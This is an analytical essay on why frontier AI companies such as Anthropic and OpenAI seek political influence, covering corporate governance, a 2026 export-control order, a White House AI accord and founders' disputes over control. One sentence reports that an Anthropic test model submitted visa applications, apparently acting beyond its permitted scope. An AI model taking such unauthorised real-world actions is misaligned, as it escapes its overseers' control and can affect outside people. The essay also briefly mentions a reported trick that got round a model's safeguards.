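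Even real influence improves policy only if the company is right about what good policy is. P stands for the company's own judgement, and its staff have spent years in a business that depends on certain claims being true, such as the claim that careful labs should build powerful AI quickly. Anthropic notes that several states have passed transparency laws it supported. This shows that legislators agreed with Anthropic, and perhaps that it influenced them, but it is too early to tell whether the laws make anyone safer.

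### Could an outsider have the same influence?

If a nonprofit could do as much for AI policy without building models, a company would not need billions in revenue for that purpose. Public First Action, which trains no models, is a useful test. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had announced only its first donation by then, so most of the money seems to have come from others. Some of those donors may have made their fortunes in AI, and the group does not have to name them. Still, a profitable company in any industry could have funded it just as well.

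Individual experts can also gain influence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, led the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 countries supported. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and leaving probably made people listen to him more. Few researchers are as famous as these two, though companies that can train a frontier model are also rare.

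Anthropic anticipated part of this objection in a footnote to its 2023 essay. It argued that ordinary customer access is not enough for serious safety research, because a researcher may need to retrain the model or examine its internal workings. This is a good argument for access, but it doesn't follow that the researcher has to work for the company that owns the model. A law could require labs to give outside researchers this access. The UK and US governments have already set up institutes with technical staff, and anyone can retrain or examine an open model, though the most capable models are usually closed.

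So a lab's advantage seems to be real but narrow. It knows about its unreleased models before anyone else and knows what a safety measure costs in practice. It has no special knowledge of questions such as who should pay when an AI agent causes damage, or whether states should keep their own laws. The chain therefore supports having a careful lab at the frontier more than it supports trusting that lab's whole political programme.

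### What the legal structures permit and require

Anthropic's legal form and governance make it easier for the company to give up revenue if the people in charge want to, but they don't oblige it to give up any particular amount.

According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, its directors must balance profit, the company's public purpose, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The duty doesn't specify how much of one they may trade for another. Directors could give up a billion dollars for a small gain in safety, or accept a small risk to earn a billion dollars, and claim in either case to have balanced all three.

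The freedom still matters. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. The price was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interest as well.

Enforcement of the balancing duty is weak. Under Delaware law, directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have made it. Only shareholders can sue, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A safety group could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue, but most shareholders have little reason to bring a case that would lower profits if it succeeded.

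The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply the missing pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit properly when a decision could have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The trustees must receive advance notice of certain major board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

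The trust's main power is over the board, but that power is limited. Its majority on the seven-seat board consists of four directors, and Ortutay found that it elects only three of them outright. It nominates the fourth, who may have the deciding vote, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Before the listing, it had not used all the power it already had. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post from early October, one of the trust's board seats had been empty since May, and the chief executive could cast the deciding vote in a tie.

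The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, enough to fill the other three seats. Selling more ordinary shares does not dilute their vote, so outside investors cannot outvote them as long as they agree among themselves. If they deadlock, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

Suppose Anthropic could release a risky new model and earn $5 billion from it within months. The directors may either delay it or, if they have considered the risks, release it. The trust cannot order a delay. It could replace three directors, but not a majority without the founders' cooperation. The founders could accept the delay and ignore complaints from shareholders, or choose the $5 billion. The structure therefore protects the founders if they want to give up the revenue, but it could hardly force them to. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Kevin Frazier,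 a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees a gamble on their character, and this seems even truer of relying on the founders.

OpenAI is subject to a more direct check. It too is a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee is not required to use this power, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In ordinary cases, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

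### Where the growth would stop

Critics object that the argument can justify unlimited commercial growth. Every sale pays for compute, so a company can describe any product launch or price cut as support for its mission.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the argument justifies only enough revenue to pay for a place at the frontier. Once a lab is there, doubling its sales adds little to what it knows or how seriously officials take it, so c in the formula for the chain falls towards zero. But competitors keep raising the amount a lab must spend to stay at the frontier. A lab that needed $1 billion to keep up one year may need $10 billion soon after, so the revenue it needs is always higher than its current sales.

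Anthropic's record is mixed. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of selling it. It may have given up the chance to create the market by doing so. It also limited the first release of Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it for cyber defence. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as pushing that frontier.

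Anthropic could answer the objection better by naming in advance the revenue it would refuse. Its ban on sales to Chinese-controlled companies is one such limit. The 2023 essay sets another in principle, that Anthropic would push for a halt if safety looked unsolvable, but it gives no measurable sign that outsiders could use to judge when that point had come.

### Investors and suppliers

The best evidence that investors and suppliers can make even a mission-driven lab act like a profit-maximiser comes from OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Four days later, after staff revolted and investors pressed hard for his return, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the dispute was about trust, not AI safety. But the board had full legal authority and still lost to people who could take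 away the company's money and staff.

Anthropic is better protected against investors. Its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and the founders can defeat a shareholder revolt. The company is also not about to run out of cash. But suppliers can withhold chips without having a vote, and employees with valuable shares can leave for a competitor. The spending commitments may be the tightest constraint, because a company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing needs customers who will spend on a similar scale.

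Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These pledges reduce the founders' personal reasons to seek profit, but not necessarily the company's, because a higher share price means more money for good causes. Some early supporters are unconvinced, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

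### What Anthropic told investors

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. One might expect a company with a large m to warn its new shareholders about that cost. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and in the passive voice. The prospectus also treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. It presents AI that helps build better AI as the core of the business plan, and warns that the company will lose to its competitors without it.

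If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic would give up more for safety than it told investors, that supports the policy view, but readers have to take the claim on trust. A simpler reading is that the prospectus is accurate and the company expects to give up little. Amodei spoke of an "obsession with safety" at the Nasdaq exchange on the day of the listing, as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but this doesn't settle the matter because the remark required no sacrifice. The prospectus at least warned shareholders that directors might weigh other interests alongside theirs, which will make it harder for shareholders to complain later.

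Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did. A company that cared about safety might behave this way, even though the condition sounds like an excuse. Suppose a two-month delay for extra testing would cost a lab $3 billion if it waited alone, because customers would go elsewhere, but only $500 million if the law made every lab wait. A lab that valued the testing at $1 billion would refuse to wait alone and would lobby for the law.

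A lab that cared only about profit would normally oppose the law, since even $500 million is a loss. But it might support the law if the delay kept competitors from catching up. To tell such a lab from one that wanted better policy, an outsider would need to know whether the lab was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down, and whether it kept asking after it fell behind.

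## Third view: influence is protection against the state

Investors and suppliers can put pressure on a lab, but only a government can ban its product overnight. The protection view holds that frontier AI companies seek influence over government for this reason. On this view, they expect little benefit in most years but spend money on the relationship in case the state threatens their business, much as a factory buys fire insurance. In the formula, influence raises s, the chance that the state leaves the business intact.

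Even a small risk can justify the expense. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought, $20 million of political spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a permanent shutdown by one in 70,000.

The view does not explain why a company wants to survive. Shareholders may want the profits and founders may want to continue the mission, and either motive would lead them to seek the same protection. Protection differs from investment because its value depends on how threatening the government is, so a company with nothing to fear from the state would have no reason to seek it.

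### How a government can close an AI company's market

US export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. The department usually publishes a rule for a whole class of products, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter.

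A procurement ban stops government agencies from buying a company's products and can also drive away private customers. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, and the Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from defence work. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

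The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand internal documents before accusing a company of wrongdoing. In a consumer case, it can also force a company to delete a model. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists an FTC inquiry among the company's open disputes with Washington. Anthropic also warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. These cases usually take years, so they drain a company's resources more than they threaten it suddenly.

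Presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies fill government orders ahead of private ones. A president might use it to demand computing time, or access to a model that its developer would rather not sell. Lawyers disagree about whether the act could force a company to retrain a model or remove its safeguards.

Nationalisation is the most extreme power and the hardest to use. The constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Buying Anthropic at $1.4 trillion would cost about a fifth of annual federal spending. The government could gain much of the same control over a lab more cheaply by threatening to use its other powers.

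Companies differ in how exposed they are to government action. An order against one model would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google, because they sell little besides their models, while Google's advertising business would barely be affected. Google's size, however, makes it a more obvious target for antitrust cases.

### The June 2026 export-control order

In spring 2026 the White House was moving away from its hands-off approach to AI. Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, had alarmed officials, and by early May the administration was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US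 government*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review but gave the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

The day before, Anthropic (2026) had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to regulators. On 9 June it made two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, generally available.

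On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). The government did not publish the letter at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

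Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, saying it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. An online service may know where a customer lives and pays, but it rarely knows their citizenship, and each wrong guess could have broken export law.

Mayer Brown raised several doubts about the legal basis. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees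 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

These doubts did not keep the models online. A lawsuit can take months, but Anthropic had to comply immediately. Few officials seem to have been involved in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). If a handful of officials can take a company's best product off the market, quick access to them is very valuable to the company.

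Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order, according to Roytburg. The company said the vulnerabilities Fable had revealed were minor and that competitors' models could find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic and said it had "refused to fix" the problem.

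The department relented in two steps. On 26 June it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, which ended the standoff after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety filter. Anthropic said the filter blocked the reported trick in more than 99% of cases, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

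Anthropic had added a filter that addressed the government's complaint, but it is unclear how much the filter, the visits to Washington and the lawsuit each helped to end the order. Amazon had taken its findings about Fable to the White House, which suggests that a company may need access to officials partly because its competitors and business partners have it.

The order also affected at least one company that had not received a letter. On 26 June that company released its newest models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. The company described this as a short-term step towards wider release.

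There is no public estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost. The loss was probably modest, because the models had been on general sale for only three days and older ones remained available. Anthropic still made an operating profit in the second quarter, which included all 18 days of the order.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how the order affected Anthropic's plans to go public. Its central forecast for the company's value 90 days after listing stayed near $1.1 trillion, but its pessimistic forecast fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. FutureSearch also lowered its estimate of the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. After Commerce lifted the order, the pessimistic forecast recovered to about $720 billion, and Anthropic went public in November, earlier than FutureSearch had expected. These figures are one forecaster's judgements, not measured losses,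 but they fit the protection view well because almost all the estimated damage was in the bad outcomes that insurance is meant to cover.

### The political risks in Anthropic's prospectus

When Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, it had already experienced several of the dangers it described. It warned that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" over AI safety, in a passage that Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes from Axios. The possible harms ranged from worse treatment in contracts and staff visa decisions to nationalisation.

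In an earlier version of its prospectus, which Reuters saw, Anthropic warned that the government could restrict its models again. It expected that such measures could do "significant reputational harm" whatever their final outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also wrote that the February ban and the Pentagon's designation might materially reduce its revenue.

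Anthropic's plan to continue its advocacy despite these risks is hard to reconcile with the protection view. A company that wanted only protection from the state would presumably stop provoking its leaders. Trump had attacked Amodei by name on social media only a month earlier.

One possible reply is that silence would no longer help Anthropic. Officials already know its views and might not believe a sudden change, and the company would lose the allies its advocacy had won. Speaking openly also gives a company some legal protection, because the US constitution forbids the government from punishing speech. A federal district court accepted that argument from Anthropic in August, although an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. But a company is unlikely to start a dispute with the president just to strengthen its case in court.

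A more convincing reply is that the advocacy itself could protect Anthropic from the state. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying during the June dispute that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided that it did so through a fair and transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. In July, weeks after getting its models back, Anthropic campaigned for such a power. A law of this kind would also bind officials by requiring them to give reasons and show evidence, so a lab might reasonably prefer a strict regulator to an unpredictable one.

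So Anthropic's continued advocacy suggests that it isn't simply trying to please whoever holds office, though it may still want to make the state less dangerous to itself. The policy view seems to explain the advocacy better. Anthropic was arguing publicly about AI's dangers in 2023, long before the government threatened it, and much of what it has asked for, such as transparency about risks, would do little to restrain the Commerce Department.

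### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The companies have also sought protection by cooperating with the government. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and left with a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the framework private and that smaller labs were unhappy. A month later, a coalition of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it. Companies at the meeting could learn what officials expected before a launch, while a start-up had to guess. Access that protects a large lab can therefore put smaller competitors at a disadvantage, even if nobody intends it to.

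The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the one-page document, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The companies agreed to four things, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes:

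- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment and block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to manage those controls
- an external auditor to verify that the controls work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out.

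| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' findings. A company could meet every deadline in the pledges even if no auditor has finished an audit.

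The companies seem to have given up little. Deutscher notes that they had already adopted several of the practices. They will meet regularly to develop the standards, so they will help decide what counts as compliance. In return they may have gained time. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised part of the bargain as "police yourselves", although the Accord mentions possible future laws. Sacks welcomed the Accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

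The Accord does not offer the companies much protection, because its four commitments bind only the companies. They had good reason to notice this, because the voluntary review that Trump created on 2 June gave officials no power to stop a launch, but ten days later Commerce found that power in export law.

Some of what followed looks more like submission. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force in charge of the Accord warned AI companies in October that slow incident reporting and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is a senior official at the Pentagon, which was still fighting Anthropic in court. Michael is building the system through which labs will report their failures, so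 Anthropic may have to give damaging information to an opponent.

There is little sign that the administration wanted something stricter and settled for less, which would show that the companies had influence, or that the companies accepted terms they would otherwise have refused, which would show that they submitted. The administration already favoured self-regulation, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The companies were already doing much of what they promised.

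The Accord was probably most valuable to the companies as a sign of good standing with the government. This would have mattered most to Anthropic, whose chief executive sat at the president's table seven months after Trump banned its models from federal agencies. That might reassure a customer worried about another ban.

### Timing as a test

Protection and investment can both explain why a company lobbies, but they imply different timing. If influence is an investment, spending should rise with the potential profit, for instance when the AI market grows or Congress takes up a bill that would raise the company's profits. If it is protection, spending should rise after a government threat and fall when the threat recedes, even if the company's commercial prospects stay the same.

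The June order comes close to a natural experiment. It suddenly made the state look more dangerous to Anthropic (s fell in the formula) but hardly changed forecasts of what the company could earn if left alone (F). The protection view therefore predicts a jump in Anthropic's spending after 12 June and some decline once the danger had passed, while the investment view predicts little change from the existing trend.

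The danger did not pass completely, because Commerce had shown that it could use the same power again. FutureSearch expected investors to keep allowing for that risk after the order ended. Anthropic might therefore keep its spending on protection at a higher level for years, so if that spending did not fall, it would not disprove the view.

Comparing Anthropic with Google and OpenAI, which did not receive the letter, would help show whether the threat led Anthropic to lobby more. If Anthropic's lobbying grew much faster than theirs afterwards, the threat is a likely reason. If all three companies' lobbying grew at the same rate, the letter may have alarmed the other two as well, or something else may have driven the increase. Election donations are a poor measure here because they would have risen anyway in 2026, an election year.

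A company seeking protection would focus its lobbying on the officials who can harm it, at Commerce, the Pentagon and the White House, while one seeking favourable laws would spend more of its effort on Congress. Outsiders can roughly check this because US lobbying reports list the agencies that lobbyists contacted.

Anthropic's second donation to Public First Action shows why timing alone is not enough to support the protection view. The donation came in July, just after the order, as that view would predict. But the group campaigns for stricter rules than the White House wanted, so the money was unlikely to calm a hostile administration. A later cut in spending would be better evidence for the protection view than this increase, because under the investment view a company has no reason to spend less just because its relations with the president have improved.

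## Fourth view: some leaders want political power for its own sake

On the power view, some leaders want a say over governments whether or not it brings them profit, safety or better policy, so w is above zero in the formula. They would keep paying for political influence even after they felt safe, when a company that wants only protection could stop.

This view is about people more than companies. The best argument for it is that the founders already have more money than they can use. Greg Brockman told a court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Another billion would hardly change his life, but the chance to shape how governments use a new technology is very rare. OpenAI's founders were also discussing who should control advanced AI years before they had a product to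 sell. If they were right about how powerful it would become, those discussions were about political power, even if they didn't call it that.

At least one AI leader almost certainly enjoys being involved in politics for its own sake. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political donors give because they like taking part, and a billionaire may attend a White House dinner for the same reason. The claim that a leader would give up serious money for power needs stronger evidence. Some of the evidence is in public emails. Much of the rest comes from former colleagues and opponents in lawsuits, and the people they accuse dispute it.

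### The "countries plan"

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman in the New Yorker. It describes a 2017 episode that OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) later discussed the episode as a national security concern.

Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had presented ways to avoid an international arms race over AI. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that Brockman responded by suggesting the company could make money from the rivalry between powers such as China and Russia, possibly by getting them to bid against each other. Hedley took the reasoning to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, quotes Hedley's horrified summary of the premise: "what if we sold it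 to Putin?"

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each government would pay for fear that a rival would get the technology first, although all might have been safer if none had paid. Clark added that the plan made it "kind of dangerous" for a country to refuse.

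A junior researcher recalled thinking at a company meeting that the plan was insane. OpenAI dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley believed that Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". It says that nobody took such a plan seriously and that, at most, people discussed in general terms how to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says that it reviewed documents from the time and that the plan was popular with executives.

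Clark now runs policy at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and Hedley had argued for the opposite approach, so neither is neutral. But their accounts match each other and, according to the New Yorker, the documents. The discussions probably took place, though it is less clear how close OpenAI came to acting on them.

Even if the New Yorker's account is entirely accurate, it is weak evidence for the power view, because the reported aim was to raise money. Hedley remembered that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Nobody has reported that executives planned to ask the governments for anything except funding, so the episode fits the investment view at least as well. It does suggest that some of OpenAI's leaders were comfortable with the idea of a start-up having leverage over nuclear powers.

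The same goes for another story in the investigation. Landymore reports that, starting in 2017, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When asked for a source, Altman reportedly said, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch.

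### What the founders wrote about control

The emails are better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting. OpenAI (2024) published some of them to defend itself against a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk. Others became public through the case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. OpenAI chose emails that helped its case, but neither side denies that the main ones are authentic.

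The founders made several proposals about who should be in charge.

| Date | Writer | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman | A foundation would own the technology. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide how to use it "for the good of the world" in unclear cases |
| November 2015 | Altman | The board of a nonprofit would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity |
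| July 2017 | Brockman | OpenAI would become a for-profit company in 2018 and later, at a date marked with question marks, a "Government project" |
| September 2017 | Musk | Musk would "unequivocally have initial control" of the new company, but expected to end up with about a quarter of the votes on a board of 16 |

The June 2015 proposal gave five private individuals final say over a technology that Altman expected to change the world, with no role for any government. But Altman had written a month earlier that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". It is less clear what Brockman meant by "Government project". He was replying to Musk's worry that China would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work, and he might have meant state funding, state protection or a state takeover.

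The most consistent theme among OpenAI's founders was fear that someone else would have too much power. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling the power of AI.

By September 2017 Musk's colleagues had the same fear about him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, warning that Musk's terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. As evidence, they pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said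 he hated the job. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

The email also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AGI connected to "your political goals". That July, Altman had launched the United Slate, a project to find and support candidates for office in California. The question was fair and came from people who knew him well. But "political goals" could mean pursuing good policy as easily as seeking personal power, and the published emails contain no answer from Altman.

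Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Because they thought their own shares were good enough, they had not objected to Musk's control. Until they changed their minds, two of the founders had been willing to give up control of what they expected to be the most important technology in history in exchange for money, which is the opposite of what the power view predicts.

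Musk may have had other reasons for wanting control. He was OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his share should reflect that. According to OpenAI, he also said on a call that he didn't care about equity for its own sake but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. If so, neither profit nor political power was his final goal.

The 2026 trial added vivid testimony but little proof. Altman testified that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk said that maybe it should pass to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said the founders had felt that no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting after the other founders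 refused him absolute control. Altman and Brockman were both defendants with an interest in making Musk look power-hungry. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so no court has settled whose account is right. Musk has said he will appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

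These arguments were all about control of a company, so they are relevant to influence over government only if one accepts the founders' belief that whoever controlled AGI would have power comparable to a state's. Someone who believed that could also have sought control only to keep it from a worse person. Each founder could sincerely want to prevent a dictatorship even if the others suspected them of seeking one.

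### Musk's politics and Tesla's sales

Musk provides the best test of whether a leader would give up revenue for influence. He gave about $300 million to Republican campaigns in the 2024 election, then led the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and spending. Many of Tesla's customers were Democrats. *Elon Musk's 'polarizing and partisan actions' may have cost Tesla* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that early in 2025 Tesla's investors pleaded with Musk to step back from the government.

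*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) used monthly vehicle registrations in US counties between March 2020 and April 2025 to estimate the damage to Tesla's sales. It compared counties with different shares of Democratic voters, because a simple comparison of sales before and after Musk's political turn would also have captured the many other changes in the car market.

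Tesla was gaining ground in Democratic areas until October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. The gap in monthly Tesla purchases between a hypothetical all-Democratic county and an all-Republican one was growing each month by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles. After the purchase, the gap shrank by about 0.05 a month. Gillingham and colleagues attributed the difference between the two trends, about 0.2, to Musk. If the earlier trend had continued, Tesla would have sold about 1.02 million more cars by April 2025.

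The second method compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars, rather than assuming that trends would continue in a straight line. Sales of those other cars had risen in Democratic counties by almost exactly as much as Tesla's had fallen. This method produced an estimate of 1.26 million lost sales, equal to 83% of the cars Tesla sold in the period.

Both estimates assume that Musk's politics didn't affect Republican buyers. Gillingham and colleagues checked this with a survey and found that the error was probably small, between an 8% underestimate and a 5% overestimate.

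CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* (2025) objects that Tesla also had ageing models, more competition and fewer people left who wanted a Tesla and did not already own one. Comparing counties removes the effect of any such cause that affects Democrats and Republicans equally. But Democrats had bought far more Teslas, so the company may have run out of new customers in Democratic areas first. Neither method fully rules this out, and the true loss could be well below a million cars.

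The starting date is a bigger problem for the power view. Buying Twitter and loosening its moderation angered many people, but it was not clearly an attempt to influence government. In the first method, the monthly loss grows steadily, so about 70% of the total had occurred by the end of November 2024, the month of the election. The second method suggests that the decline sped up around then, but the figure of a million cars still doesn't measure the sales lost because of Musk's role in the Trump administration.

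A German study, *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Butschek and Tenschert, 2026), better isolates the effect of a political act. It found that after Musk endorsed Alternative für Deutschland, a far-right party, in late 2024, Tesla's sales fell in left-leaning districts relative to right-leaning ones. It estimates that Tesla lost at least 6,500 sales in the first half of 2025, worth at least €241 million, or about €37,000 a car. At the same price, the American losses would come to roughly €38–47 billion of revenue, over a hundred times what Musk spent on the election.

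Musk's companies also gained from government decisions while he was close to Trump, although it is hard to say how much that relationship helped. In April 2025 the Space Force awarded SpaceX about $5.9 billion in future launches. The same month, the federal road-safety agency eased rules Tesla had disliked on reporting crashes that involve automated driving. In July the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. But SpaceX was already the leading launch company and would probably have won a large share of the launches anyway. The Pentagon also gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts of the same size as xAI's.

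Other policies hurt Tesla. CleanTechnica notes that the administration's neglect of fuel-efficiency rules cost Tesla income from selling regulatory credits to other carmakers. Congress also ended the federal tax credit for electric-car buyers in September 2025. Musk either had little influence over these decisions or did not use his influence to protect Tesla's sales.

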